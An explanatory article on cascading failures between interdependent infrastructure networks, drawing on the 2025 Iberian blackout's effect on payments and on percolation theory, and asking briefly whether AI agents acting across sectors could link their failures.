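# Cascading failures across interdependent networks, and whether AI agents would link sectors that used to fail separately

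## How one sector comes to depend on another

A cascading failure across networks starts in one system, such as an electricity grid, and spreads to others that cannot work without it. If a power cut stops a phone mast, a shop's payment terminal can no longer reach the customer's bank, even if the terminal's battery is charged. A nearby filling station can neither run its pumps nor take cards. The grid, phone network, payment system and fuel supply can all stop on the same afternoon, even though different companies run them.

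At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity supply failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, and in some areas it did not fully return until the early hours of the next day. *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain’s Payment Systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025), a study from Spain's central bank, found that card payments from noon to the end of the day totalled €340 million, 55% less than the €757 million on a comparable Monday three weeks earlier. Card takings fell by 46% at petrol stations and 62% at restaurants. In many areas phone and internet connections came back only two hours after the power did, so a shop with electricity could still be unable to connect to the banks.

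Electricity has long linked those sectors. The newer question is whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as give answers, would create new links as they take on work in finance, energy, logistics and communications, so that sectors that used to fail separately would fail together. Answering it requires a theory of how failure spreads between networks and some check of that theory against real outages, especially the Italian blackout of 2003.

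### Nodes, links and fallbacks

A network consists of nodes and links. The nodes are power stations and substations in a power grid, banks in the banking system, and routers in the internet. A *connectivity link* joins two nodes of the same network and carries power, data, goods or money between them. A *dependency link* joins two nodes, usually in different networks, and means that one stops working if the other does. A substation with three lines can lose one and keep working because the power takes another route, but a phone mast with no battery stops working when the substation that feeds it fails.

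Some dependencies run only one way. Cash machines depend on the power grid, for example, but it can run without them. Others run both ways. Grid operators monitor and switch distant substations over communication lines, and the equipment on those lines needs electricity. *Interdependent networks* are networks with dependency links in both directions.

The engineering literature uses these words more loosely. Its standard source, *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), counts any connection through which the state of one infrastructure "influences or is reliant upon" the state of another, a definition that *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) reproduces. If a rise in the price of electricity affects a haulage company but its lorries keep running, there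 is a dependency by the 2001 definition but not in the strict sense. Network theory mostly uses the strict sense because the mathematics is easier, so its results describe harsher conditions than most companies face.

Dependencies also form chains. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, call a dependency first-order if one facility serves another directly, and second-order if it acts through something in between. A shop has a first-order dependency on the electricity that runs its till. Its second-order dependency on the electricity that runs the phone mast serving it is much easier to overlook. A generator at the shop would cover only the first.

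The *coupling strength*, written *q*, is the share of nodes in one network that cannot work without a node in another. Cremades and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of Spain's cash machines have an alternative power source, so in a long power cut their coupling strength to the grid is roughly 0.96 or higher. Most cash machines also contain a small battery that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, enough for an orderly shutdown, and hardly any need to shut down if power returns within five minutes. A value of *q* therefore means little without the length of the outage.

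A *fallback* keeps a service running without something it normally depends on, so fallbacks lower *q*. Payment terminals had batteries that last about 24 hours in ordinary use, longer than the blackout, and dead batteries do not seem to have been a major reason for the fall in card payments. Many large shops had generators, and some could also accept chip-and-PIN cards offline, with the terminal checking the card and PIN without contacting the bank. Most small shops had neither, and their transactions fell by more than 80% at the worst moments.

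Backup power for phone masts varied between operators. According to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, Portuguese base stations typically rely on batteries, with about two dozen mobile diesel generators for a country with some 13,000 5G stations. *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, found that robust backup power greatly reduced the outage for one Portuguese operator, while limited backup led to widespread collapse of service at another. These two operators had different values of *q* in the same power cut. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) singles out the operator MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries.

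The simplest fallback was cash. González Constán (2026) points out in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* that notes and coins are the only means of payment that needs no equipment, electricity or internet connection. But people get cash from cash machines, which were mostly not working, so this fallback worked best for those already carrying some.

### Four kinds of interdependency

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted dependencies into four kinds, and analysts still use the scheme. They wrote after the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite failed in 1998 and during California's long power crisis.

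In a *physical* dependency, one sector relies on goods or resources from another. For example, a coal-fired power station relies on trains to deliver its fuel. The US Congressional Research Service (2007) described freight rail and power generation as "mutually dependent network industries", and treated the coal stockpile at the plant as the backup when deliveries run late.

Under the 2001 definition quoted by Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015), an infrastructure has a *cyber* dependency if its state depends on information that an information infrastructure transmits. Card payments are an example from finance. In the usual online mode, the terminal sends a request to the customer's bank, which checks the customer's identity, the balance and the risk of fraud before approving the sale. If the message cannot get through, the customer cannot pay by card in this mode.

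*Geographic* dependence arises when one local event can damage two facilities, even if they have no functional connection. A flood, for example, can disable a telephone exchange and a substation on the same river. Communications cables that share a tunnel or bridge with another company's pipes face the same risk.

The last kind, *logical*, originally covered whatever did not fit the other three. The 2001 paper compares it to a control scheme that ties an agent in one infrastructure to an agent in another ("agent" here does not refer to AI). In practice it mostly means human decisions, rules and prices. Petit and Lewis give an example from logistics. In 2013 a train carrying oil derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people, and the inquiries that followed forced changes in the rules for such shipments. A change like that can affect a refinery far from Quebec, even if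 its own track and data lines are intact. The Spanish blackout also had logical effects, since some shops closed and some customers put off purchases simply because nobody knew how long it would last.

Logical dependencies are the least studied of the four. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) criticize analysts for treating them as a catch-all for "human factors" and rarely including them in assessments. The effect of one firm's decision on another's is much harder to trace than a cable on a map.

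### Common cause or propagation

Two sectors can fail together because one fault hits both directly, which is a *common-cause failure*, or because one sector's failure causes the other's, which is *propagation*. Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche (2008) call propagation a cascading failure in *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures*.

The same list of outages and start times can result from a common cause or from a failure that spread from one sector to another. Suppose that at one o'clock a town's phones are dead and no shop can take a card. A power cut may have stopped both the phone mast and the tills, in which case a sturdier phone network would not have helped the shops. Alternatively, the shops may have generators and charged card terminals, but the mast's batteries have run flat and the terminals cannot reach the banks. In that case the failure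 spread from communications to payments, and buying more generators for the shops would waste money.

When card payments stop during a power cut, the tills may have lost power, or the phone mast that connects them may have. A shop with its own generator can help identify the cause, because its tills still have power. If it cannot take cards either, the missing phone connection is to blame. The order of recovery also helps, since card payments return with the lights if the tills were the problem, but return with the phone signal, perhaps two hours later, if the mast was the problem.

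The 2025 blackout allows a large-scale comparison of this sort, because Spain's islands and its two North African cities, Ceuta and Melilla, kept their electricity. BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) found that card spending by the bank's customers in the blacked-out areas was 41 percentage points below the average for ordinary Mondays in April 2024. Spending by customers in the places that kept power was also down, by 7 points, which a local power cut cannot explain. CaixaBank Research found that online spending fell outside the mainland too, and thinks this was probably because servers on the peninsula were down, which would be propagation. The evidence is only suggestive, because the BBVA baseline is a year old and some islanders may have been travelling on the mainland that day. Still, it points to an effect that reached places that still had power, and that was much smaller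 than the direct effect of losing electricity.

Whether a failure counts as propagation or common cause also depends on which sectors one compares. In the Spanish blackout, failure propagated from the grid to the phones, while the phones and the shops' tills failed largely from a common cause, the loss of grid power. Laprie and colleagues note that a common-cause failure can start a cascade, and they add the *escalating* failure, in which one breakdown makes an independent one worse. Their example is the North American blackout of August 2003, when a failure of monitoring software kept operators from containing a fault on the power lines.

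Common causes are a particular problem for fallbacks, because a second provider protects only against faults it does not share with the first. Late in the afternoon of 28 April, simultaneous problems at the main and alternative communications providers disrupted Spain's instant-transfer system.

### What an AI agent adds to automation

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools or accounts, for example by placing a trade, dispatching a lorry or changing a router's settings. Machines have long done some of this work. A protective relay cuts off a power line when the current passes a set limit, and trading programs buy and sell by rules that their programmers wrote. Each does one job in one sector, and an engineer can usually work out in advance how it will respond to a given input. An agent receives a goal, often in ordinary language, and works out the steps itself, and the same underlying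 model can serve a bank and a port at the same time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mentions these properties (work across domains, use of external tools, long sequences of action) and argues, without measurements, that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on shared models. In the older vocabulary, an agent that acts on data from another sector creates a cyber dependency, one that reacts to another firm's decisions creates a logical dependency, and a fault in a model that many firms use is a common cause.

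### Percolation on a single network

For simple cases, percolation theory gives the exact amount of damage a network can take before it breaks into small fragments. Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced the theory in 1957 to describe how a fluid spreads through a porous material. When a very large network loses nodes at random, the largest group of remaining nodes that are still connected is called a *giant component* if it contains a substantial share of all the nodes. Nodes inside the giant component count as working, and those in the small fragments outside it count as lost.

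The standard example is a random network in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link and each node has four links on average. If a share *p* of the nodes survives, each node reached on a walk outwards from a survivor has, on average, four further links, and 4*p* of them lead to other survivors. The walk can keep branching through the network if 4*p* is greater than 1; otherwise it soon runs out of nodes. The *collapse threshold*, *p_c*, is therefore 1/4, which means the network keeps a giant component until 75% of its nodes are gone.

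The size of the giant component comes from a similar argument. Let *S* be its share of the original nodes. A node belongs to it if the node survives, which has probability *p*, and if at least one of its links leads into the giant component. The chance that none of them does is *e*^(−4*S*), so

*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−4*S*)).

Solving this for different amounts of damage gives the following.

| Nodes removed at random | Original nodes in the giant component |
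|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 75% | 0% |

With half the nodes gone, four in five of the survivors are still connected to one another. After that the decline gets steeper, but there is no sudden jump. The giant component is already tiny just before the threshold, and it shrinks to nothing at the threshold. Physicists call this a *second-order transition*, which is what gradual collapse means here. An operator watching such a network would see it getting worse well before it collapsed.

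The percolation model removes nodes at random, whereas an attacker would target the best-connected ones. It also ignores load. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines and may overload them, so a grid can black out even while its network is still connected. Laprie and colleagues describe a separate family of models for this, in which each failure adds to the load on the remaining components. Percolation still provides a baseline for a network that depends on nothing outside itself. The gradual decline in the table can become a sudden collapse once two such networks depend on each other.

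## How failure passes back and forth between two networks

Percolation theory also gives the amount of damage at which two interdependent networks collapse. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) calculated this threshold for the simplest case, with a power grid and the communication network that controls it in mind. The pair tolerates much less damage than either network would alone. At the threshold, the share of surviving nodes that still work drops from about half to zero. The 2003 Italian blackout motivated the study, but the result is mathematical, and few real systems meet its assumptions.

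### The model, step by step

In this model, two networks, A and B, have the same very large number of nodes. A could be the power grid and B the control network. Connectivity links join nodes at random within each network, independently of the links in the other. Every node in A has a two-way dependency link to exactly one randomly chosen partner in B. The coupling strength *q* is therefore 1 in both directions, and no node has a fallback. Failure then spreads as follows.

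1. A random failure removes a share 1 − *p* of the nodes in A, leaving a share *p*. The partners of the removed nodes stop too.
2. Some survivors in A have lost their connection to A's giant component. They stop working, and so do their partners in B.
3. These losses break B into pieces. Every node outside B's giant component stops, and so does its partner in A.
4. The new losses in A cut off more of its nodes, so the process goes back to step 2 and repeats until a round removes nothing.

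The nodes still working at the end form the *mutual giant component*. Any two of them are connected by a path in A and a path in B, and both paths use only nodes in the component.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with three nodes in each network. If one network is a power grid and the other is its control network, the cascade starts when substation 1 fails. This cuts substation 2 off from the rest of the grid, so it fails too. Control nodes 1 and 2 then lose power. Control node 3 was connected to the rest of its network only through them, so it stops working. Substation 3 then fails for lack of control, even though it is still connected to the grid.

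The model has no clock and no repair crews, and like percolation on one network it ignores load.

### From the cascade to two equations

When a random share *x* of A's nodes is left, *P_A*(*x*) is the fraction of those nodes that lie in A's giant component, so the working share of the whole network is *x*·*P_A*(*x*). *P_B*(*x*) is defined the same way for B. For a random network with average degree *k* (the average number of links per node), *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*kxP*), which is the earlier single-network equation in different notation.

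The initial failure leaves a share *p* of A's nodes, and a share *x*₁ = *p*·*P_A*(*p*) still work after A breaks up. Only the partners of these working nodes remain in B. They are in effect a random sample of B, because B's wiring is unrelated to A's, so the share of B still working after it breaks up is *x*₁·*P_B*(*x*₁).

The next stage is harder, because the nodes left in A all belonged to A's giant component and so are not a random sample of A. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in a preprint with the same title, handle this by substituting an equivalent random failure. The break-up of B removed a fraction 1 − *P_B*(*x*₁) of A's working nodes, at random with respect to A's wiring. Removing the same fraction of all the original survivors in A would leave the same giant component, since the extra nodes lost had already stopped working. A is therefore in the same state as if a single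 random failure had left a share *x*₂ = *p*·*P_B*(*x*₁) of its nodes.

The same substitution works at every later stage, giving *x*₃ = *p*·*P_A*(*x*₂), *x*₄ = *p*·*P_B*(*x*₃) and so on. The cascade ends when these numbers stop changing. Let *x* be the final equivalent share left in B, and *y* the final equivalent share left in A. Then

*x* = *p*·*P_A*(*y*)

*y* = *p*·*P_B*(*x*)

and the share of nodes still working is *x*·*P_B*(*x*), or equally *y*·*P_A*(*y*). The equations always have the solution *x* = *y* = 0, which is total collapse. The pair survives if they also have a solution above zero.

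### Why the collapse is abrupt

If the two networks have the same average degree, *x* equals *y* and we need only the equation *x* = *p*·*P*(*x*). On a graph, its solutions are the values of *x* where the curve *p*·*P*(*x*) crosses the diagonal line on which height equals *x*. For *k* = 4, the curve stays at zero until *x* reaches 1/4, because a single network with less than a quarter of its nodes left has no giant component. The curve then climbs steeply and levels off a little below *p*.

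With light damage, the curve rises above the diagonal and crosses it twice. The cascade starts on the right, at *x* = *p*, and moves left in steps until it stops at the first crossing it reaches. More damage lowers the whole curve and brings the two crossings together, until at *p_c* the curve only touches the diagonal, at *x* = 0.44. With slightly more damage, the curve lies entirely below the diagonal, so the cascade continues to zero and the working solution disappears abruptly from 0.44 instead of shrinking gradually.

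In a single network the corresponding crossing slides all the way down to zero before it vanishes. Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, make the comparison easier by leaving the cascade out. They merge each node with its partner into one node with two sets of links. Such a node belongs to the mutual giant component if it survives, if at least one of its A-links leads into the component, and if at least one of its B-links does. For two networks with the same average degree, the working share *S* therefore satisfies

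*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kS*))²,

which is the single-network equation with the bracket squared.

Because of the square, the pair of networks has either a large mutual component or none. Suppose that *k* is 4, no node has failed, and a candidate component contains 1% of the nodes. A node's chance of having a link into it through one network is about 3.9%. That is more than the 1% needed to maintain the component, so in a single network it would grow. The chance of having links through both networks is only about 0.15%, which is too low to maintain a mutual component of that size.

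The threshold follows in two lines. Write *u* for *kS* and rearrange:

*pk* = *u* / (1 − *e*^(−*u*))².

The left side, *pk*, is the average number of surviving neighbours per node. The right side has a minimum of 2.4554, at *u* = 1.2564, so the equation has no solution above zero when *pk* is below 2.4554. The threshold is therefore *p_c* = 2.4554/*k*, and the working share just above it is 1.2564/*k*. For a single network, the bracket is not squared and the right side falls to 1 as *u* goes to zero, so the threshold is 1/*k* and the working share there is zero. Two coupled networks with an average of fewer than 2.4554 links per node have no mutual giant component even before any damage.

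Buldyrev and colleagues supported their derivation, which Jerrum and Makai (2019) describe as heuristic, with simulations of networks of up to 128,000 nodes. Molloy's *Sets that are connected in two random graphs* (2012) proved the threshold for two networks of equal average degree, and Jerrum and Makai's *The Size of the Giant Joint Component* extended the proof to networks with unequal average degrees. Jerrum and Makai also showed that in a very large pair below the threshold, almost certainly no mutually connected piece of more than two nodes survives.

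The overlap of the two networks' giant components can be much larger than the mutual giant component. In Molloy's figures, at the threshold with no nodes removed, each network's own giant component holds about 89% of the nodes and the overlap holds about 79%, but the mutual giant component holds only 51%. Many nodes in the overlap reach the rest of network A only through nodes that do not work in network B, so the cascade removes them later.

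### Two networks with four links per node

For *k* = 4 the threshold is 2.4554/4, or 0.614, so the pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes in A are gone, whereas a single network collapses once 75% are gone. The equations for *S* give the share of nodes still working at each level of damage.

| Nodes removed at random | Working share, one network alone | Working share, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
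| 0% | 98% | 96% |
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 25% | 71% | 64% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |

At 10% damage, the coupling does little extra harm, so an engineer who tested the pair with small failures would find it almost as sturdy as a single network. But the share of nodes still working drops from 31% just above the threshold to zero just below it.

The stages of the cascade show how the pair gets from 60% to zero when 40% of the nodes are removed.

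| Stage | Network that breaks up | Share of nodes still working |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial failure) | 60% |
| 1 | A | 53% |
| 2 | B | 43% |
| 3 | A | 39% |
| 4 | B | 36% |
| 5 | A | 34% |
| 6 | B | 33% |
| 7 | A | 31% |
| 8 | B | 30% |
| 9 | A | 28% |
| 10 | B | 27% |
| 11 | A | 25% |
| 12 | B | 22% |
| 13 | A | 18% |
| 14 | B | 11% |
| 15 | A | 0% |

In a single network, the failure would stop at stage 1, with 53% still working. In the pair, B then loses nodes that A had kept, and the damage goes back and forth. The loss per stage shrinks from 9 percentage points at stage 2 to about 1.4 at stage 8, then grows again. By the end of stage 14, the damage to A is equivalent to a random failure that left 22% of its nodes. That is below the single-network threshold of 25%, so A has no giant component left and everything stops working.

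### How much depends on the assumptions

Engineers can check whether a substation needs a particular control node. The rule that only the giant component works is harder to defend, since a small island of a grid may keep running if it has a generator. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (Di Muro, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2016) instead lets any connected group of at least *s* nodes work. In randomly wired networks, the collapse is still abrupt if *s* is 3 or more. If *s* is 2, so that a pair of linked nodes can keep working, the collapse is gradual and the threshold falls to 1/*k*, the same as for a single network.

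With *k* = 4, allowing groups of three to work raises the threshold in their equations from 39% of nodes removed to about 50%, and reduces the final drop from 31% of all nodes to 13%. Local islands that can run on their own would therefore help a great deal, even if they did not remove the jump.

Equal average degrees are also close to the worst case for the jump. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review of the early results, reports that the threshold and the drop both shrink as one network becomes much better connected than the other. If A keeps an average of four links per node and B has twenty, the same kind of equation gives a collapse when about 65% of nodes have been removed, with a drop of about 12%. A very densely connected partner rarely breaks up, so it sends little damage back.

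Coupling only some of the nodes softens the collapse, and coupling more than two networks makes it worse.

### Why hubs stop helping

Real networks often have a few *hubs*, nodes with far more links than the rest. The standard model is a *scale-free* network, in which the share of nodes with *k* links falls off as *k*^(−*λ*). A single scale-free network is extremely hard to break by random failure, because random failures seldom hit the hubs, which keep the remaining nodes connected. If *λ* is 3 or less and the network is very large, it keeps a giant component however small the share of nodes that survives random failure.

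A broad spread in the number of links per node, an advantage in a single network, becomes a weakness in a coupled pair. Each hub depends on a random node in the other network, where most nodes have few links. If that partner loses its connection, the hub fails too, however many links it has. For the same average number of links, a broader spread also means more poorly connected nodes to offset the hubs. In simulations of 50,000-node networks with an average of four links per node, Buldyrev and colleagues found that pairs with a broader spread could take less damage. The most robust pair, in which every node had exactly four links, collapsed when about 41% of nodes were gone.

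In the preprint's example with *λ* = 3, every node has at least two links and the average is about 3.6. Two such networks coupled at random collapse after losing about 25% of their nodes, whereas two ordinary random networks with the same average collapse after losing 31%.

*Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) changes only the pairing in the original model, giving each node a partner with the same number of links, so that hubs depend on hubs. The tolerable loss rose from 25% to 68% for the same scale-free network, and from 18% to 35% for ordinary random networks with three links per node. So the weakness comes from the random pairing, and hubs are harmless if their partners are equally well connected. The paper argues that real networks tend to pair hubs with hubs, which is plausible for a large substation and a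 large control centre, but it offers no measurements. If real networks do follow this pattern, the original model overstates the danger for networks with hubs.

Hubs can also make the jump very small. In *Avalanche Collapse of Interdependent Networks*, Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2012) studied randomly coupled pairs of scale-free networks with *λ* close to 2 and found that the collapse is still a jump. But for *λ* = 2.1 they approximate its height as about four nodes in a million, and they warn that it could look gradual in a simulation. "Abrupt" in this theory means only that the working share does not shrink continuously to zero, and the size of the jump depends on the networks.

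### Why the cascade slows down near the threshold

When half the nodes are removed instead of 40%, the *k* = 4 pair collapses in only four stages, as its working share falls to 40%, 25%, 13% and then zero. The cascade takes longer when the damage is nearer the threshold. On the graph, each stage moves *x* by the gap between the curve and the diagonal. Just below the threshold, the curve passes very close to the diagonal without touching it, so the cascade moves through that region in tiny steps. The preprint shows that the number of stages grows as 1/√(*p_c* − *p*), so cutting the distance from the threshold to a quarter roughly doubles the number of stages.

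In *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks*, Zhou, Bashan and colleagues (2012) explained what happens to individual nodes during this slow phase, or *plateau*. They measured the *branching factor*, the average number of new failures that each failure causes in the next round. Early in the cascade it is below one, because both networks are still well connected, so damage shrinks as it passes between them. As nodes fail, each further loss cuts off more of the others, and the factor rises to about one, where the cascade neither grows nor dies out. The *k* = 4 table shows the same pattern around stage 8, where each stage removes almost as many nodes as the one before.

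At this point chance decides the outcome. A run of failures that cause no others can end the cascade, and both networks survive. If the cascade continues, the accumulated losses push the branching factor above one and both networks collapse. Dilmoney and colleagues attribute the abruptness of this collapse to the way each failure in coupled networks makes the next one more likely to spread. They contrast this with an epidemic, which slows by itself because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

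They also calculated that, for a pair exactly at the threshold, the chance of collapse depends on *n*³/*N*, where *n* is the number of nodes that fail at the start of the plateau and *N* is the size of each network. If each network is a thousand times larger, ten times as many of these failures give the same chance of collapse, though they make up only a hundredth of the share of the network they did before.

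The plateau also lasts longer in larger networks. Zhou and colleagues found that the number of stages at the threshold grows as the cube root of *N*, while Buldyrev and colleagues had reported the fourth root. Both results are correct, but they apply to different thresholds. Each simulated pair has its own threshold, which differs slightly from the theoretical one because the wiring is random. Buldyrev and colleagues ran all their pairs at the theoretical value, so most were slightly off their own threshold and their cascades ended sooner. Zhou and colleagues located each pair's own threshold by removing nodes one at a time.

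There is some warning before the threshold. Baxter and colleagues showed that the working share falls ever more steeply as the threshold approaches, and that its distance from its final value before collapse shrinks as the square root of *p* − *p_c*. In the *k* = 4 pair, raising the share of nodes removed from 38% to 38.6% lowers the working share from 37% to 31%. The number of nodes that stop when one more node fails also grows, without limit in an infinite network. Some of these losses depend on a single "keystone" node, which would be a good candidate for protection. When a collapsed pair's connections are restored, there is no similar warning before a mutual giant component appears.

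The slow phase has also appeared in a laboratory experiment. In *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024) stacked two thin grids of indium oxide, which superconducts when cold enough, separated by a layer that blocks electric current but conducts heat. Current within each grid represents the connectivity links, and heat passing between the grids represents the dependency links. When a segment switches between its normal and superconducting states, it gives off more or less heat, which can make a segment in the other grid switch too.

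With both grids in the normal state, the experimenters lowered the current to just below the critical value. The resistance stayed almost constant for up to thousands of seconds, then dropped abruptly to zero. The electrons and heat vibrations act within a millionth of a second or less, so the delay had to come from the long chain of segments tipping one another. The measured branching factor was below one on the safe side of the critical current, equal to one at the critical current, and above one beyond it. The duration of the resistance plateau grew as the cube root of the number of segments, as in the simulations of Zhou and colleagues. Small samples gave off too little heat to couple the grids strongly, so the change in them was gradual.

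So the mechanism exists in at least one physical system. But the heat in that sample could reach every part of the other grid, much as a node's random partner in the model can be anywhere in the other network, whereas a substation usually depends on nearby equipment.

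## Partial dependence, more than two networks, and geography

Few real sectors depend on each other as completely as the two networks in the basic model. Relaxing the model's assumptions one at a time makes sudden collapse less likely in some cases and much more likely in others.

### The critical coupling strength

Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, let only a share *q_A* of the nodes in network A depend on B, and a share *q_B* of the nodes in B depend on A. As before, a random failure leaves a share *p* of A's nodes, and *x* and *y* are the equivalent shares left in B and A when the cascade ends. The equations become

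*x* = 1 − *q_B*(1 − *p*·*P_A*(*y*))

*y* = *p*(1 − *q_A*(1 − *P_B*(*x*))).

In the first equation, a share 1 − *q_B* of B's nodes is unaffected by failures in A, and the rest survive only if their partners in A do. The second equation applies the same rule to A after the initial damage. If both coupling strengths are 1, these are the equations of the basic model.

When every node in B needs A, as phone masts without batteries need the grid, the collapse is abrupt only if more than 20.8% of A's nodes need B in return. This threshold is the same for any two random networks with the same average number of links per node, provided they are well enough connected. At exactly 20.8%, with an average of four links per node, B shrinks smoothly to nothing as the share of A's nodes removed approaches 54%, at which point a fifth of A's nodes still work. If no node in A needs B, damage never returns to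 A, and neither network collapses abruptly. In this model, services that use electricity without helping to supply it cannot turn a gradual failure of the grid into a sudden one.

Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, worked out the case in which both networks lose a share 1 − *p* of their nodes at random and both have the same coupling strength *q*. One equation is then enough:

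*x* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *p*²*q*·*P*(*x*).

At the collapse threshold, the two sides, drawn as a line and a curve, just touch. As *q* falls, the touching point slides down towards *x* = 1/*k*, where a single network loses its giant component, and the jump gets smaller. The critical coupling strength, *q_c*, is the value at which the touching point arrives there. *P*(*x*) is then zero, so *p*(1 − *q*) = 1/*k*. The line and the curve must also have the same slope, which means 2*kp*²*q* = 1, since *P* rises at a rate of 2*k* just above its threshold. Eliminating *p* gives

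*k*(1 − *q_c*)² = 2*q_c*.

For *k* = 4, the solution is *q_c* = 0.5. The equation for *x* gives the following results for other coupling strengths.

| Coupling strength *q* | Nodes removed from each network at collapse | Working share just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 29% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0% |
| 0 | 75% | 0% |

The first row is the fully coupled pair from the basic model. It collapses when each network loses 22% of its nodes, rather than when one network loses 39%. The two networks lose different nodes, so a 22% loss in each leaves only 61% of the pairs (0.78 × 0.78) intact.

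Fallbacks at half the nodes would therefore remove the jump in this example. But batteries run down, so *q* rises during a long power cut. Two networks that would have failed gradually in the first hour may have a *q* above the critical value by the evening.

Extra connectivity links between the networks also help. If an airport closes, passengers may be able to continue by train, even though airports and railways also depend on each other for passengers. Hu, Ksherim and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation in Interdependent and Interconnected Networks*, studied pairs with both kinds of link. If the two networks depend on each other completely, adding one connectivity link per node between them has the same effect as adding one within each. For *k* = 4, the pair then collapses after losing 51% of one network's nodes instead of 39%, though still abruptly. When dependence is only partial, some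 pairs drop suddenly to a smaller working share and then decline gradually to zero, and extra connectivity links can turn a gradual collapse into an abrupt one.

### Four sectors that all need one another

Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, extended the basic model to *n* networks, joined in a chain, a star or any other pattern without loops. Each node belongs to a set of *n* partners, one per network, and the whole set stops if any member does. To keep working, the set needs a link into the mutual giant component through every one of the networks, so the bracket in the single-network equation now appears *n* times:

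*S* = *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kS*))^*n*.

For *k* = 4, four networks collapse together after one of them loses about 12% of its nodes, assuming no node in any of the four has a fallback.

| Number of networks | Share of nodes that must survive | Nodes removed at collapse | Working share just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 12% | 58% |
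| 5 | 0.96 | 4% | 67% |

The drop also gets larger with each added network. If 10% of the nodes are removed from a four-network system, 70% still work, but if 13% are removed, none do. Six networks would need an average of at least 4.07 links per node to have a mutual giant component, so with an average of four they would not work even undamaged. Real economies have more than six sectors that rely on one another, and they keep running. Fully dependent, randomly wired networks therefore describe them poorly, and the 12% is not a forecast for any real set of sectors.

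Much of the fragility comes from nodes with a single link. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, compared random networks averaging five links per node with regular networks, in which every node has exactly five. Five coupled random networks collapse when one of them loses 24% of its nodes, while the threshold for five coupled regular networks is 40%. In the random networks, a set of five partner nodes is quite likely to include at least one that is poorly connected, and its failure can bring down the other four.

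Loops of dependence can be far more dangerous. Suppose a substation needs a telephone exchange, which needs a fuel depot, which needs a different substation, and so on. If the partners are chosen at random, such a chain can run through a large part of all three networks. The 2010 paper estimates that the failure of about ln *N* nodes would then stop almost everything, or about 14 in networks of a million nodes. If each loop instead leads back to the substation where it began, the formula for *n* networks still holds.

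Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013), in *Percolation of a general network of networks*, combined loops with partial dependence. Each network depends on *m* others with coupling strength *q*, and each loses the same share of nodes at the start. The critical coupling strength is

*q_c* = (*k* + *m* − √(*m*² + 2*km*)) / *k*.

For *k* = 4, this value is 0.5 with one partner network, 0.38 with two and 0.31 with three. Four sectors that each depend on the other three with *q* = 0.2 would therefore fail gradually, keeping a giant component until each had lost 51% of its nodes. Above a *q* of about 0.42, they would have no working state even without damage, whereas four fully dependent networks without loops do have one. This is because a node's partners in different networks no longer form a closed set, so each failure can start chains of others. The pattern of the dependency links can therefore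 matter more than their number.

### Short links and long dependencies

Most infrastructure links join nearby places, whereas a link in a random network can join any two nodes. Bashan and colleagues represented geography with square lattices, in which each node is linked to its four nearest neighbours. But they placed the dependency links at random, so a node's partner could be anywhere in the other lattice.

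In this model, any coupling above zero makes the collapse abrupt. This follows from the slope condition used to find *q_c*. Just above its threshold, the giant component of a random network grows at a finite rate. In a lattice it grows in proportion to (*x* − *p_c*)^(5/36), which is infinitely steep at the start, so the slopes can match at the threshold only if *q* is zero. Two random networks with *k* = 4 and *q* = 0.5 shrink gradually to nothing, while two lattices with the same coupling collapse abruptly while about half their nodes are still working. Fully coupled lattices collapse when each has lost 17% of its nodes, whereas a single lattice collapses at 41%. Bashan and colleagues expect the same abruptness in any real network whose links have a typical length, as power lines do.

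They also joined several outer lattices to a central one, which is roughly how other sectors relate to electricity. The central lattice collapses first, and always abruptly, because it receives damage from all the others. If there are few outer lattices, they collapse with it, but if there are many, the central lattice fails under lighter damage and the outer ones lose some nodes at that moment but keep working. With *q* = 0.2, for example, an outer lattice keeps working after the centre collapses if more than 74% of its nodes survived the initial failure.

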